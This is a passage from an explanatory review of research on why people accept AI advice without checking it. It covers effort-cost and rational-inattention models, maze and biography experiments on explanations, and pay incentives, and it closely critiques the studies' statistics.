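Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives and conclude that people can overrely even when they are fully rational and perfectly informed. Their remedy is a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. A bonus of λ/P_H, here about 12 cents, raises the threshold back to the person's own accuracy. (They tried such bonuses on 180 people, and a version limited to questions where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance.)

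The derivation has no option to verify, so the person either takes the AI's answer or starts from scratch. It assumes that she knows how likely the AI is to be right on each question and trusts this figure. It also treats a reward and a penalty of the same size as interchangeable, since only their sum affects its result. But *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reviews research suggesting that people tend to speed up when good performance earns a reward, and to slow down and take care when poor performance brings a penalty. A ten-cent fine might therefore produce more checking than a ten-cent prize.

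Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to the AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. The model assumes that payoffs are proportional to how often she delegates, so she does best by delegating always or never, unless both give the same payoff. A small change in her speed or in the AI's accuracy can therefore move her abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked. The switch becomes gradual if each additional share of the work is more burdensome to delegate than the last.

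### When good advice stops people from investigating

Except when a person chooses how long to check, the models so far treat effort as coming in fixed amounts. Economists have a more flexible model called *rational inattention*, which began with Christopher Sims. In it, a person chooses how much information to gather and what to gather it about, and gathering information takes more effort the more it reduces her uncertainty. After receiving AI advice, she revises her beliefs, investigates as much as seems worthwhile, and decides.

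Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt applied the model to machine predictions in a 2024 paper. They considered a choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, and a correct choice is worth the same in either state. In this setting, machine input never made decisions worse on average. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this holds for any problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs.

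Suppose a doctor investigates until she is 90% sure either way. If advice takes her from 50% to 70% sure, she still continues to 90% but has less left to do. If it takes her to 95%, she stops there. The advice never leaves her less sure than she would have been without it.

This seems to contradict the example in which a person followed a 70% AI and gave up her own 85%, but the two assume different kinds of effort. In the threshold of Holstein and colleagues, the person's own work doesn't build on the advice, so going from 70% to 85% takes as much effort as reaching 85% from nothing. In the inattention model, she spends effort only on the additional certainty. Real advice falls somewhere between. A highlighted path through a maze gives her a head start on checking the answer, while "exit C" alone leaves her the whole maze to solve.

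AI advice can do harm when there are three possible states. Chen and colleagues imagine a treatment with a payoff of 1 for mild cases, 3 for severe cases and −3 for patients with a third condition. Not treating has a payoff of 0. Mild cases make up 30% of patients, severe cases 10% and the third condition 60%. Without AI, the doctor does some diagnostic work before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the diagnostic work leaves 0.120.

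Now an AI identifies every severe case without error, and the doctor treats those patients. Two in three of the remaining patients have the dangerous condition, so she treats none of them, and further tests no longer seem worth their cost. The mild cases she used to find therefore go untreated. Her decisions are now worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, about 18% less than before, but she is still better off because she has stopped paying for tests. None of the AI's advice was wrong, so a count of accepted errors would show no overreliance.

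Advice can also harm decisions when some cases matter more than others. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a reviewer sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one that matters much less. When advised that a case is probably routine, she starts to consider the routine category, which she had ignored before, and puts less effort into telling the serious ones apart. The quality of her decisions falls by only about 0.6%, and she is again better off once effort is taken into account. Such harm disappears when every right answer is worth the same, however many categories there are, provided the effort of acquiring information is measured using entropy, as is standard in these models.

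That proviso matters for experiments such as Rosa's questions and the mazes, where every right answer pays the same. If people given AI advice in such a task are less accurate overall than people working alone, this model can't explain it. The likelier reasons are fixed costs of effort, misjudgement, or not thinking about the question at all.

More informative advice doesn't always improve decisions in these models either. Chen and colleagues show that wherever some advice does harm, making advice gradually more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. Partial information may be enough to stop a person from investigating but too little to replace what she would have found. Making advice easier to understand can lower the quality of decisions for the same reason. Chen and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

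### Getting the estimates wrong

All of these results assume that the person has correct beliefs about the AI, but she may not. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the stakes are $0.50, and a 15-second check that catches nine errors in ten costs 5 cents and gains 9. If Rosa believes that the AI is right 95% of the time, she estimates the gain at about 2 cents and skips the check. She also skips it if she wrongly believes that she would catch only three errors in ten, because she then estimates the gain at 3 cents. A person who makes the opposite mistake, thinking she catches nine errors in ten when she catches three, spends 5 cents' worth of time for a gain of 3 cents.

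Huang and colleagues extend their model to let workers misjudge the AI's accuracy. Workers who overestimate it delegate more, and the quality of the work falls in more cases. Those who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of the benefits of AI but also avoid some of the harm.

Experience doesn't reliably correct an overestimate of an AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time answers ten questions without an error about one time in ten, and an AI that is right 95% of the time does so about six times in ten. Someone who has seen ten right answers has therefore learned little about whether to check the eleventh. If nobody tells her which answers were wrong, she finds errors only by checking, so the less she checks, the longer she will tend to take to discover that she should check more.

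Early checks are worth more than the formula implies, because they also teach a person how good the AI is. Griffiths (2020) makes the general point in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that information is more valuable the more often a person can use it. Someone about to take 1,000 suggestions from a new system should check many of the first ones, even if no single check is worth the effort on its own.

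Deciding whether to check advice also takes effort. When one cent is at stake, a check is worthwhile only if it takes half a second or less, and the decision itself would take longer than that. Griffiths calls the study of such problems *rational meta-reasoning*, or working out how best to use limited thinking. He gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which can always be solved in twenty moves or fewer. Finding the shortest solution takes an enormous table, whereas the fastest human solvers learn a few dozen to a few hundred short routines and need around 50 moves. Similarly, it might be sensible to accept all advice of a certain kind and never reconsider, a habit Rosa may have formed after her practice round.

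If *p*, *q* and *c* are whatever the person feels them to be, some set of values will make any behaviour rational under the effort-cost account, including Rosa's. Researchers can test the account only by measuring these quantities separately, or by changing one and seeing whether checking moves in the predicted direction.

### Rational for whom?

It can be rational for a worker to accept AI advice without checking it even when this leaves her employer worse off. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker has 14 units at stake and her employer has 26, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of her effort. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so doing the task herself instead of accepting the AI's answer raises her expected payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units before effort. If the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort, and she is too poor at spotting errors for checking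 to be worthwhile, she accepts the AI's answer without checking it. The employer then loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 units in accuracy and saves at most 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 in effort, since no task in the example takes the worker more than 5 units.

A better AI can make this worse. If its accuracy rises to 70%, any worker whose effort costs more than 0.7 units delegates. A worker whose effort costs 1 unit, who used to do the task by hand, will now delegate it, and the employer loses 1.3 units of accuracy to save 0.3. Improving a worker's ability to catch errors can also backfire, if she becomes good enough to want to delegate but not good enough to match her own manual work.

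Huang and colleagues illustrate the model's quantities with the records of one clinician who read 38 cases for 14 conditions each. A case counted as right only if all 14 readings matched the experts'. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, in about a third less time. The AI alone got 14 right. They present this as a way of fitting the model to data, not as a test of it, and the two-case difference could easily be chance. But it illustrates the trade-off the model describes between saving time and getting cases right.

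These models count harm to patients only to the extent that the clinician or the hospital loses from it. Suppose an AI reading is wrong 1% of the time and a five-minute check would correct 90% of the errors. The doctor's time is worth $120 an hour, so the check costs $10. If an error does $10,000 of harm to the patient, the check is worth $90 to the patient. But if the doctor stands to lose only $500 from an error, in trouble or reputation, the check is worth $4.50 to her, and she skips it. Her choice is rational by the checking rule, although the patient would gladly pay the $10.

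The value of a check also depends on how much harm the advice would do if it were wrong. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that judging a decision means accounting for how harmful each kind of error is. Their example is a doctor who follows up a skin mark as a possible melanoma even though psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse. If a missed melanoma does 100 times the harm of a false alarm, then checking an "all clear" that is wrong 1% of the time is worth twice as much as checking a "melanoma" that is wrong half the time. Users often know only an AI's overall accuracy, and they can't work out from that which of the two to check.

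An employer or regulator who wants the doctor to check can make her bear more of the harm, through liability or audits. Her personal stakes would have to rise from $500 to about $1,100 before the five-minute check was worth her time. They could instead make the check quicker. With $500 at stake, she would start checking once it took less than two and a quarter minutes.

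## Do people check more when checking is easier?

If people skip checks because checking takes too much work, making it easier should lead them to check more and accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations, such as a highlighted route through a maze, are the obvious way to make checking easier. But in studies comparing advice with and without explanations, people who saw explanations often accepted as much wrong advice, and sometimes more.

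### Explanations that didn't help

Many early studies were hard to interpret because the AI was much more accurate than its users. If explanations led people to follow it more often, their answers improved whether or not they had understood anything. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether a text was positive or negative in tone, or answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw an explanation. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the result, explanations, even those written by humans, did not make people more accurate than the AI's answers alone. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working without it.

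On the dual-process account, the explanations made the AI look competent and people did not examine them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations saved people no work, because judging the tone of a text was too easy to need help and the arguments about LSAT questions were too complicated to follow. Both accounts were proposed after the results were known. Testing them required a task in which experimenters could vary how hard the question was and how hard the explanation was to use.

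The researchers' first attempt, two experiments with questions about Wikipedia text, failed. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and some participants saw the AI's answer highlighted in it. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the results. Among participants given five paragraphs without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching the text, so five paragraphs were apparently not much more work than one. The researchers also revised their theory. They had expected explanations to add work on easy tasks, but now expected only that explanations would not reduce it. Their later success with mazes is therefore weaker support for the theory than it would have been on a first attempt, although they registered most of the maze hypotheses in advance.

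### Small, medium and large mazes

Study 1 used the 80%-accurate simulated AI and the four-exit mazes, in sizes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and this route crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Beforehand, six crowd workers had tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one failed.

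In each half, 85 people did small and medium mazes and another 85 did large ones. Large mazes took longer, so the second group did half as many and saw only about three wrong suggestions each in the main round. The researchers predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance in medium and large mazes but make no difference in small ones, which people can solve quickly anyway.

They report the differences between groups without naming the units. Some of the intervals in a later study run past 150, which rules out percentages, and the outcome is a choice between accepting and rejecting, so the units are almost certainly *log-odds*. The odds of accepting wrong advice are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. A difference of 1 in log-odds means that one group's odds are about 2.7 times the other's. The last column of this table makes the conversion:

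| Maze | Suggestion only, compared with highlighted route (log-odds, 95% interval) | Odds of accepting wrong advice without the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 times as high (0.2 to 8.8) |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 times as high (0.7 to 8.0) |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times as high (2.4 to 16) |

In the large mazes, highlights clearly reduced overreliance. The estimate implies that a typical person who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions without highlights would accept about 21% with them. In an exploratory analysis, highlights also made people more accurate in large mazes, which Bansal's explanations had not done. The reduction in overreliance appeared again in Study 4, a later experiment on pay.

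The results didn't support the prediction for medium mazes. The researchers suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for highlights to save much work. But the interval runs from slight harm to a benefit larger than the one estimated for large mazes, so the data don't show that highlights had no effect.

The data also don't establish that highlights made no difference in small mazes. The paper counts this prediction as confirmed because the interval includes zero, but that interval is the widest of the three. The estimated benefit grows with maze size, as the theory predicts, but the intervals overlap, and the paper reports no direct test of whether highlights helped more in large mazes than in medium ones.

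There was little overreliance to reduce in small mazes. Among people who saw only the suggestion, the odds of accepting a wrong one were about 53 times as high in medium mazes as in small ones (interval 13 to 240). Even if people accepted 80% of wrong suggestions in medium mazes, this ratio would mean they accepted only about 7% in small mazes.

### Routes that are harder or easier to check

In Study 2, the researchers gave 170 more people the AI's route in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up" and so on) instead of highlighting it. To follow such directions, people have to keep their place in the list while tracing the route through the maze. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights, both in medium mazes (a log-odds difference of 1.63, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.78) and in large ones (1.63, from 0.69 to 2.57).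 In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions did no better than people who saw only the suggested exit, whatever the size of the maze.

The people who saw highlights came from Study 1, so the experimenters did not randomly assign participants to the two kinds of explanation. Differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have contributed to the result, but they would have to be large to produce a fivefold gap in the odds.

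In Study 3, the researchers tried to make errors as obvious as possible and used only large mazes. One new group of 16 people saw an *incomplete* route, which stopped where the AI had crossed a wall. Another group of 15 saw a *salient* route, which turned blue after the wall. The researchers compared both groups with those from the earlier studies. They had not registered any hypotheses.

Nobody in the salient group accepted a wrong suggestion, so overreliance was 0%. The researchers conclude that overreliance has no floor. But the group had only 15 people. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one wrong suggestion, a group that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

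A rate of zero also explains why the estimated difference between the group with no explanation and the salient group is so large and uncertain, at 41.7 in log-odds with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8. Zero acceptances correspond to log-odds of minus infinity, so the data put no upper limit on the difference. Only the lower end of the interval is informative, and it confirms that people accepted far less wrong advice when the route turned blue.

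The incomplete route had a smaller effect. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 28 times as high with no explanation as with the incomplete route (a difference of 3.34 in log-odds, from 1.31 to 5.36). But there was no clear difference between the incomplete route and the ordinary highlighted one (1.48, from −0.49 to 3.60).

No real AI could offer these two explanations in quite this form, because a system that could detect that its route crossed a wall could find another route instead of colouring the mistake blue. In the experiment, the blue appeared only when the suggestion was wrong, and participants had practised with feedback, so someone who had learned what it meant could reject the suggestion without looking at the maze. Study 3 therefore shows that people reject advice once they know it is wrong, but it doesn't show that an ordinary system could alert them to its errors.

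### How much people will give up for an explanation

The first three studies inferred how much effort checking took from the size of the maze and the form of the explanation. Study 5 tried to measure what explanations were worth to people, using *cognitive effort discounting*, a method that the psychologist Andrew Westbrook and colleagues published in 2013. A participant chooses between a harder task for a fixed reward and an easier one for less. The experimenter adjusts the smaller reward until the participant has no preference between the two. If she finds 70 credits for the easier task as good as 100 for the harder one, avoiding the extra effort is worth 30 credits to her.

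Seventy-six people practised with an AI that gave explanations, then made five choices between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for a smaller reward. The smaller reward started at 50 credits. A hundred credits were worth ten cents in medium mazes and five cents in small ones. Half of the people compared highlighted routes in small and medium mazes, and the other half compared highlighted and written routes in medium mazes.

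According to the text of the paper, the reward for the easier option should fall each time a participant chooses it and rise each time she refuses it, as in a binary search. The printed formula does something else. If R₁ = 50 is the first offer and R₀ = 0, it sets the next offer to

(Rₜ + 100) / 2 after she chooses the harder task, and

(Rₜ + Rₜ₋₁) / 2 after she chooses the easier one.

A participant who takes the explanation at 50 credits is next offered (50 + 0) / 2 = 25. If she takes it again, the next offer should fall, but the formula gives (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5. If she takes the explanation all five times, the offer ends at about 33 credits, which gives the explanation a value of 67. A proper binary search would have halved the offer each time, ending at about 1.6 and giving a value of 98.

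The formula may be a misprint, or the software may have used it as printed. If it did, the results understate the value of explanations to the participants who liked them most, and the final number is not the point at which a participant was indifferent. Choosing the explanation more often would still lower the final offer, so the direction of the differences between groups is probably correct.

Participants valued highlights about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7). They valued highlighted routes about 19 credits more than written ones (9.5 to 27.8), or just under two cents a maze. Both results fit the theory, since people would pay more for explanations that should save them more work.

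Vasconcelos and colleagues say this demonstrates that people strategically decide to overrely. But someone could value a highlighted route because it reassures her or lets her accept the answer faster, without using it to check the answer. The method also requires people to compare effort and money explicitly, and people who can do this when asked may still not do it while solving mazes.

### Hard to solve or hard to judge

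A year later, a German experiment seemed to find the reverse. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's answer appeared above each biography. For 97 participants, highlights also marked the words that had most influenced the AI, for or against its answer.

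Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers spread evenly over the five professions. They used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong and for which most of 12 volunteers had chosen a different answer from the AI's. Each participant judged nine of the 14 alone and then saw the other five with the AI's wrong answer, mixed with 14 biographies that it had got right.

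One of the easiest cases described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her teaching career at an elementary school. The AI called her a professor. One of the hardest described the founder of a centre that helps children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement. The AI said psychologist, but the right answer was teacher.

Converting the researchers' fitted models into percentages for an average participant gives the share who chose the AI's wrong answer:

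| Biographies | Without AI | With the AI's answer | With the AI's answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Highlights seemed to help only with easy biographies, but the evidence is thin. The test of whether the effect of highlights changed with difficulty gave p = 0.039 for agreement with the AI and p = 0.118 for accuracy. None of the three separate comparisons between the two AI groups was significant (the smallest p was 0.14), and only three biographies counted as easy and three as hard. The first column shows that half of the participants would have made the AI's mistake on the hard biographies without any AI.

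Even taken at face value, this result doesn't contradict the maze studies, because the two teams meant different things by difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A larger maze takes more work, but anyone who does the work can find the exit and be sure of it. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, and rereading it wouldn't settle whether the woman is a teacher or a psychologist.

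In the checking rule, larger mazes raise *c*, the effort a check takes, but leave *q*, the chance that it repairs an error, high for anyone willing to trace the route. Harder biographies leave *c* about the same and lower *q*. Highlighting a route makes it easier to check, but highlighting the words "learning difficulties" in a biography only shows why the AI said psychologist. It doesn't help a reader who is unsure whether that answer follows from them.

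Fok and Weld had already proposed a principle that covers both results. They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that this matters more than whether they faithfully describe the AI's reasoning. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but if an AI suggests 89 and 97, one multiplication shows whether it is right. Even a completely accurate description of how the AI searched for the numbers would be less useful.

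The tasks in the two experiments differ in these terms:

| Task | Explanation | Finding the answer alone | Checking it with the explanation | Overreliance compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Highlighted route | Quick | Quick | No clear change |
| Large maze | Highlighted route | Slow | Much quicker | Much lower |
| Large maze | Written directions | Slow | Still slow | No clear change |
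| Clear biography | Influential words | Quick | Quick, because the reader can tell the answer | Probably somewhat lower |
| Ambiguous biography | Influential words | Uncertain | Uncertain | No clear change |

Explanations seem to have helped with clear biographies but not with small mazes, though both are easy. This may be partly because people rarely accepted wrong exits in small mazes, whereas about one in five accepted the AI's answer to a clear biography.

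Other experiments fit the distinction between work and knowledge. In 2021 Xinru Wang and Ming Yin showed people how much each feature of a case had contributed to the AI's prediction. According to Zhang and colleagues, this led people to rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's work on detecting deception, which people find very hard, explanations increased overreliance. In 2020 Ana Valeria Gonzalez and colleagues found that some explanations helped people spot errors in answers to open-ended factual questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the work such questions take without an explanation.

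Fok and Weld also claim that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If so, the success in large mazes may be an exception, because a user can easily check a route shown through a maze, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made every route perfectly faithful to the AI's answer. They acknowledge that many common explanations, such as lists of influential features, don't necessarily tell a user whether the prediction is right. A doctor who learns that a patient's age and blood pressure drove a prediction still needs to know whether those facts justify it.

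Checking can also be possible but take too long. The same paper mentions a study in which clinicians said they had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. With that evidence, they would know how often the AI is right (*p* in the checking rule), which would help them decide when to skip a check.

### Two suggestions instead of one

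Another way to make checking easier is to give people something to compare the AI's answer with. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each with a brief explanation. Some questions came from existing tests of knowledge, fact-finding, reading and reasoning. Others asked participants to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The researchers showed the two answers only for questions where the model had low confidence, and compared the results with those of people who had answered without help.

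The suggestions helped mainly when the AI was right:

| The AI's own answer | Questions | People without help | People who saw two suggestions | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

When the AI was wrong, people still took one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. This differs slightly from the usual measure of overreliance, because the researchers counted the AI as wrong if its most frequent answer over 20 attempts was wrong, so one of the two suggestions could still be right. People who took a suggestion on these questions were correct 22% of the time, which suggests that overall, people gave one of the AI's wrong answers about 48% of the time (61% × 78%). Some of them would have chosen the same wrong answers alone.

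Xu and colleagues had no group that saw only one suggestion, so they can't tell whether adding a second helped or hurt. Only 46 people saw two suggestions, and the researchers recruited them separately from the unaided group.

They then read through the questions and concluded that whether suggestions helped depended on how hard they were to check. Suggestions worked well when they gave people a specific claim to look for in a long text. Ten of the 24 questions on which people gained from a correct suggestion came from a reading comprehension test with long passages. Suggestions that were nearly right also helped, because people could easily correct them. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on tedious questions, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where a careful person working alone would get the right answer. On these, people seemed to use the suggestion to avoid the work.

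This fits the effort-cost account, but the researchers formed the interpretation after seeing the answers and never varied how much effort checking took. They also found failures that have little to do with effort, in which suggestions misled people about which caption was funniest and which films were similar. Nobody can verify such answers as they can verify a route, and Xu and colleagues think that people gave up their own good judgement because they trusted the AI too much.

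One apparent success is also ambiguous. Suggestions sometimes led people to recognise that an assistant in a transcript was malicious. The researchers describe this as people looking again after a warning, but the assistant was malicious in all of those cases, so anyone who simply believed the warning would have scored just as well.

### Does an obvious error need any weighing?

Every change that reduced the effort of finding errors in the mazes also made the errors easier to notice. A supporter of the dual-process account could say that a blue line catches the eye, interrupts quick acceptance and prompts the person to look again, without any weighing of effort against reward.

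The effect of the highlights can be read the same way. When the suggested exit is wrong, the highlighted line passes through a wall, showing a conflict that people would otherwise see only once they started solving the maze. But in a maze of 2,500 squares, most people would find one crossed wall only by following the line. The large benefit from ordinary highlights therefore suggests that many participants followed at least part of it.

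Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in how often people accepted wrong advice with written directions and with no explanation. This is a problem for one part of the dual-process account. If an explanation's mere presence makes the AI seem competent, as Buçinca and colleagues propose, people with written directions should have accepted more wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that hard explanations don't act as an extra signal of trust, but their estimates leave some doubt about medium mazes. In those mazes, the log-odds of accepting wrong advice were 1.63 higher with written directions than with highlights, but only 0.92 higher with no explanation than with highlights. This implies that the odds of accepting wrong advice were about twice as high with written directions as with no explanation. The figures come from separate models with wide intervals, so the difference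 could easily be chance, and it doesn't appear in the large mazes.

The incomplete route is harder to explain by the effort of checking. Seeing whether a line reaches the exit takes a second or two, even in a large maze. If people skipped checks only when checking took too much effort, almost nobody would have accepted a route that stopped halfway, yet some did. They may not have realised that a broken line meant an error, since they had probably seen only one during practice. With 16 participants, a few such misunderstandings would be enough to produce the result.

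On easy biographies, only 4% of people working without the AI chose its wrong answer, so nearly everyone who read the text could tell that it was wrong. With the AI's answer above the text, 21% chose it. They may have skimmed because a right answer earned them only a penny. Or they may have read the whole biography with "professor" already in mind and found it plausible, which would be anchoring. Xu and colleagues saw something similar on some reasoning and science questions. When the right answer was the second of the two suggestions, people seemed to fix on the first and discount the second.

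Zhang and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they had thought about the AI's answer and how seriously they had considered changing their own. The replies hardly varied with difficulty or with whether highlights were shown, so the researchers infer that the effects were mostly unconscious. But only 91 of the 200 participants answered these questions. An unconscious effect could also fit the effort explanation, since Vasconcelos and colleagues believe that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously.

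People in the first three maze studies can't have been weighing money against effort, because they earned $4 however many mazes they solved. The biography readers earned about £8 an hour and had an AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Under the checking rule, a penny therefore justified little more than one second of checking, far less than it takes to read a biography. But many people in both experiments rejected wrong advice. If they were weighing effort against a benefit, the benefit must have been something other than money, such as pride in a right answer, a good record on the recruitment platform, or the pleasure of solving a maze, which some participants mentioned.

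## Do rewards, feedback and time pressure change how much people check?

If people weigh effort against reward, paying them for right answers should make them check more. Under the checking rule, raising the pay for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents increases the most time worth spending on checking an 80%-accurate AI's answer from about half a second to 27 seconds.

The effort-cost account would have difficulty explaining a small response to such a large increase in reward. Its supporters could say that people already cared about being right, so the extra money added little, or that people didn't expect a check to reveal anything. Either explanation may be true, but the experimenters didn't measure them. A large response would be a problem only for the strictest dual-process account, since Evans and Stanovich expect motivation to prompt some analytical thinking.

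Time pressure and feedback are less helpful for telling the two accounts apart. Both predict that hurried people will accept more advice. The intuition account predicts this because analytical thinking takes time, and the cost account because each second becomes more valuable. Both also predict that people will accept less advice after learning of the AI's mistakes, either because they lose their good general impression of the AI (the intuition account) or because they lower their estimate of its accuracy (the cost account).

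### Fifty cents a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of pay in Study 4. They gave 114 people the largest mazes. Half the people saw only the AI's suggested exit, and half also saw its route highlighted. Everyone earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The researchers showed each person both rates because people judge a gain against a reference point. The eight mazes at the higher rate could earn a person up to $4 in bonuses, as much as the usual fee for a whole session.

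People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents than at one cent. The estimated difference is 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If the units are log-odds, as in the earlier studies, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents (interval 1.5 to 4.3). In that case, a typical person who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 37% at 50 cents.

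That is a moderate effect for a fifty-fold raise. In the same experiment, highlighting the route made a difference of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), enough to take the same person from 60% to about 11%. The effect of the raise was in the direction the effort-cost account predicts, but money was probably only a small part of what people weighed, since people in the earlier studies had rejected wrong advice without extra pay.

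The account also predicts, more specifically, that extra pay should have helped mostly the people whose explanations highlighted a route. Twenty-seven seconds is probably long enough to follow a highlighted route through a large maze but may not be long enough to solve the maze without one. The analysis of pay pooled people with and without highlights, and the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

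Each person probably met only two wrong suggestions at each rate, so the estimate depends on many people making few relevant choices each. Seeing both rates in one session may also have exaggerated the response, since participants could infer from the contrast which mazes the experimenters thought were worth the effort. Doctors don't usually see the same decision offered at two rates of pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their findings extend to high-stakes work, where a mistake causes a loss rather than just a missed bonus.

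### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

Holstein and colleagues paid extra for independent work, to cancel the incentive to follow a less accurate AI. They showed 180 people up to 30 distorted photographs and asked which of 16 categories each belonged to. The AI's answer appeared beside each photograph with its confidence, in four levels from very low to very high. Participants could accept the answer or choose to solve the problem, which took them to a grid of the 16 categories where the AI's answer no longer appeared. They had five minutes in all, so time spent on one photograph left less for the others.

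The three groups of 60 could each earn at most £1.80, under different rules:

- In the baseline group, every right answer paid 6p.
- The *static* bonus paid 3p for a right answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the problem.
- The *dynamic* bonus paid 3p for a right answer and another 6p for solving, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
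|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Same, where the AI does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Same, where people do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
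| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

These reliance figures count acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The closest measure of overreliance is acceptance on photographs where people do better than the AI, which fell much less, from 22% to 15% or 13%. Most of the overall change came from photographs where accepting the advice was harmless or useful. Where the AI does better than people, acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the static bonus and to 52% with the dynamic one, which Holstein and colleagues call underreliance.

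The drop in reliance did less harm than it might seem, because many people who chose to solve a problem themselves then gave the AI's answer anyway. On problems where the AI does better, accuracy rose from 81% to 84% with the static bonus and 87% with the dynamic one. Holstein and colleagues describe the copying as gaming. One participant said they would tend to solve the task for the bonus even when the AI was right. The 45% rate overstates the gaming, because it includes people who worked out an answer honestly and agreed with the AI. In the baseline group, which was offered no bonus, 17% of answers still fitted the same pattern.

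On the effort-cost account, we should expect people to copy the AI's answer. Under the static bonus, a person earns 3p for accepting a right answer and 6p for clicking "solve" and picking the same answer from the grid, which takes a few seconds and no thought. An employer who pays for independent work therefore needs some way to tell it from copying, or she will get more clicks on "solve" without more checking. Static bonuses slightly reduced accuracy where people do better than the AI, even though fewer people there accepted its answer outright.

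The dynamic bonus looks better, but the evidence that it made people more accurate is weak. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in overall accuracy as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. But they also report its size as 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally give a *t* of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. The analysis gave participants different weights and seems to have counted those weights as extra participants. By an ordinary calculation, even the seven-point gain where people do better than the AI (0.25 standard deviations) could be due to chance, though the fall in reliance is far too large for that.

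The weights affect the averages too. The overall acceptance rate with the static bonus, 13.0%, is lower than the rate for any of the three types of photograph, which can happen only if the overall and per-type calculations weight people differently. A plain average over the three types gives 48% for the baseline, 21% for the static bonus and 33% for the dynamic one. The ranking is the same as in the overall rates, but the dynamic bonus reduces acceptance much less.

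With the dynamic bonus, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on photographs that carried a bonus and 1.0 points on the others. Only the first gain was significant, and Holstein and colleagues argue from this that the bonus directed effort to the right photographs and didn't just make people try harder. But the gains were so similar that the bonus made almost no difference to where people improved. People in the dynamic bonus group also reported a higher mental workload and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by photographs finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 with the static bonus. Whether the dynamic bonus helped therefore depends on whether an employer cares more about the share of right answers or the number.

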